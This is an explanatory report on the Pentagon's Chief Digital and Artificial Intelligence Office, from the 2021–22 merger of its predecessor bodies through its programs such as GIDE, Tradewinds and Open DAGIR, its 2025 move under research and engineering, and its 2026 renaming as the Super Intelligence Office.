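# The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, from its founding to its renaming as the Super Intelligence Office, and the programs it runs

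## What was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and why was it created?

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was the part of the United States Defense Department responsible for putting data analysis, software and artificial intelligence (AI) to use across the American military. It has been called the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) since 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

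The initials CDAO also stood for the title of the official in charge, the chief digital and AI officer. The office's new name follows President Donald Trump's order in September 2026 that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The change marks no technical milestone, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, and does not mean that the office has superintelligent systems. The office began in the winter of 2021–22 as an attempt to put four separate organisations under one head.

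### How the Pentagon is led

The secretary of defense, a civilian who answers to the president, heads the department, and the deputy secretary runs it day to day. Kathleen Hicks founded the CDAO as deputy secretary. In remarks published by Joint Base San Antonio, she described herself as the department's chief operating officer, sitting "on top of the largest organization in the world".

Under secretaries rank below the deputy, and each oversees one field: policy, acquisition, research and engineering, personnel, intelligence, or the budget. The under secretary for the budget is called the comptroller. A chief information officer (CIO) oversees networks and cybersecurity. Officials at this level who advise the secretary on a whole field are called "principal staff assistants", a rank that matters because it lets them write policy for the rest of the department.

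These officials do not command troops or buy most of the equipment. The services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) recruit, train and equip the forces, largely from their own budgets. The combatant commands, such as Indo-Pacific Command and Special Operations Command, direct those forces in operations. A central office for AI can therefore set rules and offer tools, but it needs the services to hand over their data and the commands to use what it builds.

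Trump's Executive Order 14347 of 5 September 2025 allows the Department of Defense to use "Department of War" as a secondary title, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Officials now use "Department of War" in their announcements, but the legal name remains the Department of Defense, and only Congress can change it.

### The four organisations

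Ash Carter, then secretary of defense, set up the Defense Digital Service (DDS) in 2015 to fix the department's worst software problems. He staffed it with engineers on short tours from companies such as Google and Facebook. The team became known a year later for "Hack the Pentagon", the federal government's first bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outside hackers for reporting flaws), in which hackers found nearly 140 unknown weaknesses in the department's websites. By late 2021 the DDS had about 80 people and had also worked on defences against drones and on protecting coronavirus research from hackers, according to The Record's *DoD reshuffles tech oversight*.

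The team's charter, the Department of Defense's *Director, Defense Digital Service (DDS)* (2017), gave it two unusual privileges. Its director reported directly to the office of the secretary and the deputy secretary, and could request a waiver of any department rule that hindered a project. Whoever was responsible for the rule had four business days to answer. If they refused, they had to send their reasons to the secretary or the deputy, who then decided whether to grant the waiver.

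The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) had a wider task and a longer history. According to GovAI's *JAIC*, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of advisers from business, universities and nonprofits, called for a central organisation for applied AI research in October 2016. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary, created the center by memo on 27 June 2018 and placed it under the CIO. He wanted it to deliver AI faster, spread its effects across the department and coordinate existing work, according to a summary by the law firm Covington (2018).

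Shanahan told the services and agencies to coordinate with the CIO only on AI initiatives worth more than $15 million a year. For comparison, Google's first contract on Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone video, was worth $9 million. The JAIC was also meant to supply resources that each service would otherwise have built for itself, such as shared data, reusable tools, common standards and a pool of experts, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). Shanahan made Maven the center's first large initiative. Others dealt with predicting equipment maintenance needs, disaster relief, troops' health and business processes.

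Congress raised the center's standing at the end of 2020 through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, the annual law that sets military policy. The act moved oversight of the center from the CIO to the deputy secretary and let its director spend up to $75 million on developing, buying and sustaining AI, according to C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon’s AI center* (2020). The text of the act, the U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), required the director to report to the deputy "without intervening authority" for two years from January 2021 and defined the center to include "any successor".

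The chief data officer worked in the CIO's office, where Congress had placed the post in the authorization act for fiscal 2020. The officer's job was to make common, usable data sets available across the department, and the act gave the officer the right to access all of the department's data.

Advana was a working platform that belonged to the comptroller, whose staff had first built it to help with the department's financial audit. It gathered data from many separate systems for analysis.

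The AI specialists answered to the deputy secretary, the official responsible for data answered to the CIO, the accountants held a working store of data, and a team of experienced software engineers reported to the secretary's own office. Nobody below the deputy secretary supervised all of them. This division mattered because most military AI is only as good as the data behind it. A model that predicts engine failures, for example, needs years of maintenance records in a consistent format, and somebody has to find those records, get permission to use them and clean them up.

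In December 2021, a senior defense official conceded to reporters that the department had set up the chief data officer, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Defense Digital Service to operate "as if the others don't exist", Federal News Network reported. The teams did not combine their efforts, and no one could set sensible priorities because no one could see where their work overlapped or left gaps.

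A harsher assessment from outside the department, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Two Cheers for the Department of Defense’s New Data and Artificial Intelligence*, described the department's data as siloed, noisy and unlabelled. It cited a count by the company Govini of at least 15 institutions in the department that invested in AI, each with its own processes, data and code. The count is generous, since Govini included "AI-adjacent" technologies, and having 15 sponsors would not in itself be a fault in a department of this size. The more telling complaint was that the JAIC had never settled whether to write algorithms or help the services write theirs, and could not compel a service to cooperate. The Council's follow-up, *Why DoD’s New Approach to Data and Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the center arguably lacked both the policy focus to lead on policy and the technical strength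 to lead on algorithms.

Hicks noticed the lack of analysis in her own work, and said the department was "under-gunned" for an organisation of its size. Her officials also cited China as a reason for creating the office. They said China was investing heavily in data analytics and AI to make faster decisions in war, and argued that the department could not keep pace while its own efforts were scattered.

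### Hicks's memo of December 2021

Hicks signed the founding memo on 8 December 2021. It created the position of chief digital and AI officer within the Office of the Secretary of Defense, effective 1 February 2022. The officer would be the senior official responsible for "strengthening and integrating" data, AI and digital services. Hicks gave James Mitre, one of her advisers, until 15 January to draw up a plan. The office was to reach "initial operating capability", the Pentagon's term for when an organisation can start work, on 1 February and "full operating capability" by 1 June. The memo is attached to the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022).

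The memo covered three bodies, and Hicks treated each of them differently. Their legal footing explains most of the difference.

Only the JAIC was completely absorbed into the new office. Hicks declared the office the JAIC's "successor organization", citing a law that Congress had amended a year earlier. The law ruled out any "intervening authority" between her and the JAIC's director, so she could hardly have kept the JAIC as a unit and put a new boss over its director. As its successor, the new office took the JAIC's place directly under her.

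The DDS's authority came from a department directive, which a deputy secretary can rewrite. Hicks kept the team but made the CDAO an "intervening supervisor" between it and the secretary's office.

The chief data officer was harder to move because Congress had tied the post to the CIO. Hicks therefore had the data officer "operationally aligned" with the new office, which meant working to the CDAO's priorities but still reporting to the secretary and deputy secretary through the CIO. In February she moved the data officer's staff, but not the officer, to the CDAO and asked for a draft bill that would allow the department to combine the two lines of authority.

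Hicks added Advana on 1 February 2022, "to the extent permitted by current law". It was not in the December memo, so accounts from December list three organisations and later ones list four.

The new head reported to the deputy secretary partly because of the law on the JAIC. The senior official also told reporters that large companies had moved data, analytics and AI out of the CIO's department, and that the Pentagon intended to do the same so its CIO could concentrate on cybersecurity and infrastructure. The arrangement also made it harder for the services to refuse to share their data, because they can ignore a mid-ranking official more easily than the deputy secretary. The Council on Foreign Relations analysts thought the new officer would need her strong support to make progress, and Hicks later said she had wanted an "empowered" officer.

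The office's place in the Pentagon hierarchy depended on the deputy secretary. The law guaranteed that position for only two years unless the deputy secretary chose to extend it, and in August 2025 one of Hicks's successors moved the office down to report to the under secretary for research and engineering.

### The objections

The loudest protests came from people who had worked with the DDS. Thomas Kelly, a former deputy under secretary of the Army who had supported the team there, told The Record that its work was "fundamentally different" from that of the other two bodies, which made policy and allocated resources while the DDS built things. "If something is working well, why would you change it?" he asked. A former senior official warned that an attempt to control the team would "suck the innovation lifeblood" out of it. Another thought the department was moving its technologists deeper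 into the bureaucracy while private companies were moving theirs closer to the top, and that contractors would benefit.

Kelly overstated the contrast when he said that the JAIC was not building software. The Council on Foreign Relations analysts counted building AI tools among its missions, and thought it had too many missions. But the critics' main concern was access to the secretary's office, and they had a reasonable argument there. The DDS worked fast because it could take a problem to that office without asking anyone's permission first.

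The Pentagon replied that the new office would not be a "management layer". The senior official called it "a shift in organizational construct" that would connect work already in progress. This is hard to reconcile with Hicks's memo, which used the words "intervening supervisor". It also did not address the objection, which was about speed rather than coordination. Hicks did make one substantive concession when the office opened. She gave the whole CDAO the DDS's most effective tool, the right to request waivers, with the same deadlines for a reply.

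Others worried that eliminating the JAIC, whose director had only just begun reporting directly to the deputy secretary, might look like a loss of interest in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations analysts thought this fear was misplaced because the services had begun investing in AI themselves and had less need for an advocate. But they warned that if future leaders cared less about AI, no independent center would be left to keep promoting it. Jim Langevin, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on cyber matters, supported the plan and expected it to start ridding the department of "bureaucratic stovepipes".

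### February 2022: the start, and who kept what

The office opened on 1 February 2022 with John Sherman as acting head. It had 200 to 300 people and an initial budget of roughly $500 million, according to The Record's *New DoD Chief Digital and AI Office begins work*. The Watch's *U.S. Defense Department moves closer to digital cohesion* reported that Sherman promised "end-to-end" cohesion, from data collection to advanced analysis. The office was meant to move AI out of the CIO's control, but Sherman was also the CIO and held both jobs for its first months. Both of the chief data officer's lines of authority therefore led to him.

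On the same day, Hicks signed a second memo, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), to divide responsibilities between the CDAO and other senior officials. The comptroller kept responsibility for the audit and became a customer of Advana, which he had previously owned. The CIO kept responsibility for cybersecurity, cloud services and networks, and the CDAO would help set the requirements for them.

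That infrastructure is split into separate networks for unclassified work (NIPRNet), secret material (SIPRNet) and top secret intelligence (JWICS). Much of the difficulty of military software comes from moving data and tools between them. Data can pass only through controlled gateways, and a tool that runs on NIPRNet must be installed and approved separately on the other two.

The department assigns cloud services an "impact level" based on how sensitive their data is. Impact Level 5 (IL5) is the highest level for unclassified data. It covers controlled unclassified information, such as personnel files or technical drawings that the law protects even though they are not secret. In its own history, the CDAO describes GenAI.mil, the portal through which the department's staff use commercial AI models, as certified for this kind of information. A service needs Impact Level 6 to handle secret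 data.

Hicks divided leadership on AI policy between the under secretary for research and engineering and the CDAO according to a technology's stage of development. The under secretary would lead from basic research to developmental prototypes, and the CDAO would lead from "operational prototyping" onwards, when soldiers or staff begin to use the technology for real work. A Pentagon prototype usually becomes permanent when it turns into a "program of record", with an approved requirement, a responsible manager and its own line in the long-term budget. Until then, it depends on whatever money its sponsors can find each year, and it can end when they leave.

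### June 2022, and the question of the founding year

The office reached full operation on schedule on 1 June 2022. Hicks had chosen Craig Martell as its permanent head in April, Demarest reported for C4ISRNET. Martell had led machine learning at the ride-sharing company Lyft and had never worked in the Pentagon. In December the Pentagon had said only that it did not rule out merging the four bodies. Now a spokesperson announced that they had "fully merged" and that the department would no longer use their names except for particular products, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon announces new leadership for chief digital, AI office*. The administrative transfer of staff and money was due to continue until October.

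Hicks ordered the office's creation in December 2021 and opened it in February 2022, so writers give both years as its founding. MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, dates it to late 2021, when Hicks signed the December memo. Martell (2023), in *Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that Hicks had established it in February 2022, when the position took effect and the staff began work. Hicks herself wrote in her February memo that she had "established" the office in the December one.

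Hicks had asked for a draft of a permanent charter by 1 June 2022, but the one she approved, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), did not take effect until 18 November 2024. It made the head of the office the department's chief data officer too, which ended the divided arrangement of 2021. It also cancelled the founding documents of the JAIC and the DDS, and provided for a "cadre of commercially experienced digital services experts" within the office in place of the DDS. The charter's list of the office's powers does not include the four-day rule on waivers.

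## What did the office achieve between 2022 and the start of 2025?

Craig Martell led the office from June 2022 until the end of March 2024, and Radha Plumb succeeded him that spring. Under them, the office put a good deal of working software into use but was slow to write the rules and definitions that the rest of the department needed. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise* lists three of the office's notable early products: a department-wide strategy on data and AI, an online marketplace called Tradewinds, and a first version of a joint command-and-control capability.

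Most principal staff assistants deal almost entirely with policy. Martell told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that his office had a wider job, "not only to lead and oversee, but to do and deliver".

### The 2023 strategy

Hicks published the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* on 2 November 2023. It replaced the department's 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy. Its central idea is a pyramid of priorities called the "AI Hierarchy of Needs". Good data is the base. Analytics, the models and charts that leaders need to understand their own field, are the next level. "Responsible AI", which is AI that the department designs, tests and uses in line with its ethical principles, is at the top.

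"If you do not have high-quality data, AI is a fool's errand," Martell said, according to MeriTalk. He added that a unit did not have to perfect its data before trying any AI, because putting data before AI was a logical order and not a timetable. The strategy relies on use to improve the data. For example, a commander who asks for an advanced decision model might first get a simple dashboard that shows what the existing data can support and helps the commander ask better questions.

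An appendix sets out two tests for data. The first covers quality, which includes whether the data is accurate, complete and up to date, and whether the same event appears twice. The second, known as VAULTIS (visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure), covers whether people can use the data.

Under the strategy, the organisations that produce data, rather than a central team, remain responsible for it. They are supposed to treat it as a product, with known users and clear standards. Computing infrastructure also stays decentralised where a service has special needs. AI development platforms are the main exception to this decentralisation, because few people in the department know how to build reliable AI systems. For software in general, the strategy is that leaders should first adopt something the department already has, then look to buy, and build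 their own only if neither option works.

The strategy gave the services, commands and agencies 60 days to name a team to carry it out, but did not require them to reorganise. The CDAO and a council of senior officials were to agree on measures of success later. The office also did not control most of the AI funding. AFCEA's *Data Remains Key to Military Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2023) put the whole department's planned investment in AI and machine learning at $1.8 billion for the coming fiscal year.

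Much therefore depended on the implementation plan, which was late. It was still a draft in June 2024, according to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's…* (2024) by the DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog. The office objected that it had already emailed guidance to data leaders and was following it. In its letter, the office dated that email to March 2023, which is probably a mistake, since the strategy came out eight months later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the date as March 2024 in its follow-up notes to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

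### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

The office's best-known military work concerned command and control, which is how commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. In many operations centres, analysts read data from several screens and retype it into another system, which officials call the "swivel chair" approach. The department's plan for replacing it, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), dates from 2019. CJADC2 is a concept rather than a single system, and is meant to let data pass between the services, and to allies, without retyping.

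The office worked towards that aim through the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). U.S. Northern Command, which is responsible for defending North America, had run the series before. Hicks told the CDAO to revive it in 2022, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and in the summer of 2023 she gave the office until the end of the year to deliver a "minimum viable capability", a software industry term for a first version that is good enough to use.

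The organisers run an experiment about every three months. They choose a pressing problem, such as sharing target data between services, and staff at real headquarters try to solve it with prototype and commercial software, using live data on the networks they would use in operations. What works becomes available to other users, and the next experiment builds on the results.

The office held four experiments in 2023 and declared the first capability at the last one, GIDE 8. Martell called this a "historic achievement". Hicks said in February 2024 that the capability was "real and ready now", but citing security, she would not say where it was or what it was for, C4ISRNET (2024) reported.

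Margaret Palmieri, Martell's deputy, described it more modestly. She told an audience at the Hudson Institute that it was "largely a connection of existing capabilities", with some new applications and data services, according to Breaking Defense (2024). She also said that wider access depended on the fiscal 2024 budget, which Congress had not yet passed. Connecting existing systems was the project's purpose, but her description suggests that the office had connected only a few systems for a few headquarters, not built the department-wide network that the name CJADC2 implies.

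GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) contains the best public evidence of results. U.S. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told the auditors that after adopting data tools from one experiment, it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. The command's own figure does not show whether the additional targets were correct.

Another experiment linked two large data systems so that planners could see the logistics of a proposed operation as they drew it up. They had previously collected information from operational and logistics planners separately and combined it in documents and slides. Several commands have since adopted the linked systems.

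The office worked with Britain in the 2023 experiments. "Last year, we essentially went with what we had," Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the experiments, told Breaking Defense (2024). In 2024 the office opened the series to more companies and to the other partners in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada and New Zealand).

GAO's auditors thought the experiments were promising but poorly connected to the rest of the department. The organisers had collected lessons but not shared them widely, so other units risked having to solve the same problems. The department had requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 activities in fiscal 2025, but it had no framework for deciding which projects contributed to CJADC2 or for measuring progress. Staff at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to it.

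Some obstacles were outside the office's control. Officers often mark command-and-control data as closed to foreigners, and the marking is hard to remove even when sharing the data would help the United States. Neither the CDAO nor the team that coordinates CJADC2 can change the classification rules.

### Tradewinds

A Pentagon buyer who finds a useful product usually has to hold a competition before signing a contract, which can take longer than a small company can wait. The Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace holds the competition in advance. It opened on 1 November 2022, according to the Federal Acquisition Institute.

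A company first submits a video of no more than five minutes about one product. The video must explain the problem, how the product solves it, why the alternatives are worse and how the company charges. The program collects videos each month, and a panel of technical and purchasing specialists scores them against published criteria, according to Tradewinds' *Frequently Asked Questions*. A company whose video fails gets feedback and can try again. If the video passes, the product becomes "awardable", and any government buyer with an account can watch the video, ask for a demonstration and negotiate a contract without starting a new competition.

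Macro Solutions, which uses AI to modernise old software code, went through all these steps. According to Tradewinds' *Year in Review* (2024), the company attended a webinar on the marketplace and then submitted a video called "Accelerating Legacy Code Modernization with AI". Within five days Tradewinds told the company that the panel was assessing the submission. Three weeks later the product was awardable, and within days an Air Force customer got in touch. The company later won an Air Force contract to help update an old planning system.

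The marketplace also suited buyers who did not yet know exactly what they wanted. In late 2022, Gladstone AI signed a $50,000 contract with the Air Force through Tradewinds to build applications with generative AI, which produces text or images. Jeremie Harris, its chief executive, writes that the company built five applications in a few months and threw away the first two. One application drafts lists of what could go wrong in a flight test. Its developers learned from test engineers to leave out obvious dangers, such as hitting the ground during a low flight, because safety boards were already spending hours on them.

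Martell reported 419 submissions, 119 awardable products and 13 contracts for 2023. By September 2024, according to Tradewinds, companies had submitted 967 products, of which 395 were awardable. The program said its contracts were worth more than $200 million and took an average of 51 days to award. It also said 88% of the winning companies were "non-traditional" contractors, a category that covers most newcomers to defence work.

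These figures come from a promotional report, which gives 32 as both the number of contracts and the number of organisations that had awarded them. If there were 32 contracts, only about one in twelve awardable products had led to a sale. Tradewinds clearly shortened the buying process for organisations with money and a need, but most companies that passed the assessment were listed without earning any revenue from it.

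### Open DAGIR

The department can buy faster and still become dependent on one supplier. If a single company holds the data, runs the platform and sells the applications, switching to another may be very expensive. To address this, Plumb announced Open DAGIR (Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories) on 30 May 2024 (DiNardo, 2024, *CDAO announces new 'Open DAGIR' approach to government and industry data collaboration*).

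The approach divides a software system into layers and buys them separately. The government owns the data and the infrastructure that stores and processes it, although a contractor runs the infrastructure. The government also buys department-wide licences for mature applications. A senior official gave the Maven Smart System as an example, according to Defense Daily. Other companies then compete to supply new applications that work with the same data, and they keep their intellectual property.

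The office first applied this approach to command and control. In the week of the announcement, it made one award for the basic infrastructure and licences, and another for a prototype method of bringing other companies' applications into the system. It awarded the prototype through Tradewinds, according to the Department of Defense's *CDAO Announces New Approach to Scaling Data, Analytics and AI Capabilities*. The office planned to use the experiments to try out new applications, and Tradewinds ran a first challenge for companies on supplying forces under attack.

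With Open DAGIR, the office also changed how it planned to connect the department's data. Under Martell, it had been developing a "data integration layer" to join data sources across the department. Officials under the new leadership told GAO that they planned to connect data where it already was, rather than build a single repository or integration layer for the whole department.

CDAO (2025) reported in January that outside companies had a clear route for adding applications to the Maven data environment. The office was also replacing the single contract for Advana with one open to many suppliers, and expanding a service that lets units in the field share data without going through a central headquarters. This was progress in contracts and procedures. The office had not yet published draft measures of whether the approach worked, but was about to.

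Government ownership of data also solves only part of the problem. Officials from several organisations told GAO they feared dependence on one supplier because the CDAO kept using a particular contractor's AI software in its experiments. GAO did not name the contractor. Leaving an application can still be expensive for a command that owns its data if its staff have organised their work around it. If a company keeps the design of the connections between programs to itself, rivals cannot easily plug in their own products. CDAO officials said they were working with suppliers on this, with some success.

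### Generative AI: from Task Force Lima to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

Hicks set up Task Force Lima within the office in August 2023, nine months after the public release of ChatGPT. Its job was to work out where generative AI could help the department and how to limit the risks. The task force consulted the services, commands, defence agencies and intelligence organisations.

The office meanwhile worked on a "maturity model" for judging whether a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, was ready for a particular use, since one that drafts memos acceptably may be unfit to summarise intelligence. At a workshop in February 2024, the office asked companies to comment on the idea.

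By January 2025 the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell had replaced Task Force Lima. The task force had mostly studied generative AI, and the cell was meant to bring it into use. Plumb wanted the department to be able to use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available, "in months instead of years". The cell planned to apply Open DAGIR to AI infrastructure so that suppliers would have to compete and their products would work together. It also planned a spring meeting with infrastructure providers and leading AI laboratories, several of which won contracts from the office later in 2025.

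### Drones, dashboards and development tools

One of the office's many smaller projects, Smart Sensor, put AI software on board the MQ-9 Reaper drone to recognise objects. A drone normally sends full video to its operators, which needs a strong connection. With Smart Sensor, it can identify objects itself and send much less data, so operators can keep track of a target when communications are poor. The team tried the system on a deployment in the Pacific in fiscal 2023 and retrained it to recognise targets at sea instead of on land. Martell conceded that some objectives needed more work, but said the Marine Corps was on course to begin using the system in late 2025.

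Pulse, a set of dashboards on Advana, let the secretary and deputy secretary follow progress on their priorities. By the end of September 2023, one dashboard calculated the current value of 105 of its 119 measures from data. Alpha-1 was a collection of shared tools for labelling data and for building and testing AI and autonomous systems. The office also published a voluntary toolkit for responsible AI and sent recruiters to meet more than 15,000 students.

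### Missing rules and an uncounted workforce

The department had no common guidance on how to buy AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published that June, drew on the experience of 13 private companies, which stressed issues such as who owns the data and intellectual property after a sale. Some of the Tradewinds materials covered these points, but they were informal. The merger had also delayed the department's buying guidance, which was paused until the CDAO had a clearer plan, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

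Another GAO report with the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found in December 2023 that the department had defined AI work roles and identified some relevant occupations, such as computer scientist. But it had not marked these roles in its personnel systems, and it had not made anyone responsible for finishing the job or set a deadline. The department therefore could not identify its AI specialists, count them or forecast how many it would need.

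The inspector general found confusion about the office's role. Hicks's memo had divided duties between the CDAO and the CIO, but they still disagreed about what counted as the "digital infrastructure" that the CDAO was supposed to create. More than 60 official documents still named the four predecessor organisations as their owners, and the drafts of the new charter and its instruction dealt with only six of those documents.

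| Review | Recommendations | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy and coordination (GAO, March 2022) | 7 | Six closed, one open in August 2025 |
| Buying AI (GAO, June 2023) | 4 | All open, with progress notes from about 2023–24 |
| AI workforce (GAO, December 2023) | 3 | Two open and one partly addressed in September 2025 |
| Strategy and policy (DoD Inspector General, November 2024) | 2 | One closed on publication, one open at that date |
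| Joint command and control (GAO, April 2025) | 3 | Department agreed with two and partly with one in April 2025 |

GAO has closed six recommendations from its 2022 report, most of which asked for documents. The 2023 strategy and its guidance satisfied three, which covered the contents of AI strategies, reviewing those strategies each year and measuring results. A plan for listing the department's AI projects and a memo on common terminology satisfied two more.

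The sixth recommendation asked for a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared AI development platform. The department wrote a plan, merged parts of the platform into Advana and later stopped supporting the Joint Common Foundation. GAO accepted the alternatives that users had adopted and closed the recommendation, so the closure does not show that the platform succeeded.

The 2022 recommendation still open is for the department to define who does what in AI. The charter of November 2024 was a step towards that, but by August 2025 the office had not published the directive meant to set out the duties of the services and agencies. The department expected to finish marking AI roles in its workforce by September 2026 and to complete other workforce steps by March 2027, but said it needed more money to do so.

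### Whether the office took on too much

The Council on Foreign Relations analysts had faulted the JAIC for having too many missions, and the CDAO inherited all of them along with those of three other organisations. By 2024 it was writing policy, running military experiments, testing drone software and recruiting students. It also bought daily opinion polls from 43 countries for a team that assessed competition with China. In May 2023, DefenseScoop obtained internal documents suggesting that some staff were deeply unhappy with how senior leaders ran the office.

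Martell saw the breadth as an advantage. He argued that delivering tools quickly showed the rest of the department what was worth copying, and that shared infrastructure then let others build their own. He acknowledged a tension between being ready to "fight tonight" and taking the time to "get it done right".

The inspector general warned that the department might be missing the full benefits of AI. The CDAO agreed that the warning was credible but blamed the department's "siloed structure", and said Hicks had created the office for that reason. The inspector general declined to adopt this explanation because he had not gathered evidence for it during the evaluation.

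The record partly supports both sides. The office did best when it worked with a willing partner, such as a command that wanted better targeting data or a buyer with money to spend, and worst when it needed the whole department to agree. Officials attributed the late charter to the coordination it required and to a staff shortage in a separate office that publishes policy. Neither reason means the CDAO itself was overstretched. The pause in the buying guidance is harder to excuse, because the reorganisation directly caused it. The office also left the AI workforce undefined, though building tools did not require this.

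Many of the people who had run these projects later left. DefenseScoop reported that by August 2025 the office had lost many senior leaders and technical staff within a few months.

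## Why was the office moved down the hierarchy in 2025, and what did it become?

On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg ordered the CDAO to stop reporting to him and to report to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Feinberg wanted one official to oversee military AI from the laboratory to the battlefield. His critics, including a former head of the office, thought he was demoting AI. The office has since become the part of Michael's organisation that runs the department's data platforms and its seven most prominent AI projects.

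### The people who left

The office was already losing staff when Feinberg gave the order. The best-documented losses were at the Defense Digital Service (DDS), the software team, which shrank from about 80 people in late 2021 to 14 by April 2025, all of whom were leaving. Newsmax (2025), citing Politico, reported that the director, Jennifer Hay, planned to go by 1 May, 11 others were taking deferred resignation and two more were leaving separately. Deferred resignation let federal employees resign and keep drawing their pay for several months.

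Hay said her team had expected to help the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative that Elon Musk then oversaw, automate Pentagon work, but DOGE's staff did not call on them. "Either we die quickly or we die slowly," she said, according to The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE*. A Pentagon spokesman said the CDAO would absorb the team's functions. The Pentagon had announced in 2022 that the CDAO and its predecessors were "fully merged", but the DDS evidently remained a distinct team with its own director for three more years.

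DefenseScoop called the losses in the rest of the office an "exodus", but accounts of them don't include numbers. The departures began at the start of Trump's second term, according to MeriTalk. The whole department was cutting its civilian staff at the time. About 21,000 of its nearly 900,000 civilians volunteered for deferred resignation, according to Olay in *Official*, and a hiring freeze from 28 February 2025 stopped managers from filling vacancies without special approval. The GAO later found that the department had no plan to review the effects of these cuts, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

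*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three of the ten authorised positions for overseeing the responsible use of AI were filled in February 2026. The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, according to the GAO.

The office also had three heads in about a year. Radha Plumb left in January 2025, when the Biden administration ended. Douglas Matty was in charge by the summer. On 12 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Cameron Stanley the next chief digital and AI officer. Stanley, an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private sector, still led the office when it became the Super Intelligence Office that November.

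### What Feinberg's order changed

Feinberg gave Michael's directorate "authority, direction, and control" over the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop, which obtained his memo. This is the Pentagon's usual phrase for full control of a subordinate organisation. He wanted to unify the planning, development and use of AI under the chief technology officer and to connect research more closely with operations. He also wanted to simplify management and settle who would maintain and pay for the department's large AI platforms in the long term.

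The memo gave Michael 60 days to deliver a department-wide AI strategy with measurable outcomes, and 120 days to recommend a future for Advana and the Maven Smart System, including who should run them and what they would cost to maintain. Feinberg also wanted proposed changes to the office's charter, due in 120 days according to DefenseScoop, or three months according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025).

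The clearest loss was direct access to the deputy secretary. Under Hicks, the head of the CDAO could take a dispute with one of the services straight to her. Now the head had to go through Michael, who also gave Feinberg the monthly reports on how the changes were going. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) pointed out that the CDAO had been the equal of the research and engineering office, which it now reported to.

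The office's legal duties stayed the same. Breaking Defense noted that the office had an unusual combination of powers over policy, research and buying, which the Pentagon normally divides among three under secretaries. Feinberg asked for recommendations on the charter that set out these powers but did not cancel it. In October 2026, the GAO still described the chief digital and AI officer as principally responsible for developing and deploying AI across the department.

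The effect on the office's budget is less clear, though published accounts of the memo mention no cut. Some of the office's administration moved into Michael's organisation, so it no longer had to maintain its own business office. The department as a whole was asking for much more money. Its fiscal 2026 budget request included its first separate line for autonomy and AI, worth $13.4 billion, according to MeriTalk. But that line also covered drones, ground vehicles and vessels, and only $200 million was specifically for AI and automation.

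### A single chain, or a demotion?

Feinberg wrote that the move would create "a powerful innovation engine that can deliver AI superiority from laboratory to battlefield". A defense official who confirmed the order promised reporters that the move would not create "additional review layers or bureaucratic processes". The CDAO (2025) said six days later that its new position would speed up the department's adoption of AI.

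There was a practical argument for the move. In 2022, Hicks had split AI policy between the two offices according to how far a technology had developed. A project could stall when one office handed it to the other, and only the deputy secretary could settle disagreements between them. Feinberg's order put Michael in charge of both stages.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led Project Maven and then founded the JAIC, thought the symbolism would outweigh any such benefit. Whatever the intent of moving an office away from the deputy secretary, he told Breaking Defense, "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." He also noticed that the memo did not mention the office's ties to the combatant commands, which had tested and adopted much of its best work.

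Shanahan conceded that the reorganisation would have made more sense if the department had been much further along in adopting AI. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, thought the move could succeed if AI had already reached "escape velocity" within the services, so that they no longer needed a powerful central office to push it, but he called demoting AI "pretty risky". Another former official, who asked not to be named, saw advantages in making AI a normal part of the department's work, but said that putting it under research "seems to fly in the face" of the need to deploy it quickly and widely.

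Horowitz developed the case against the move with Plumb, who had led the CDAO until that January. They argued that the department's problem was adopting AI rather than inventing it, since plenty of successful pilot projects had never spread. Putting the office under research, they said, would signal to the military that AI was still an experiment. They also predicted that the office's products and policies would have to go through the "normal, slow administrative and budget process" that had held AI back before.

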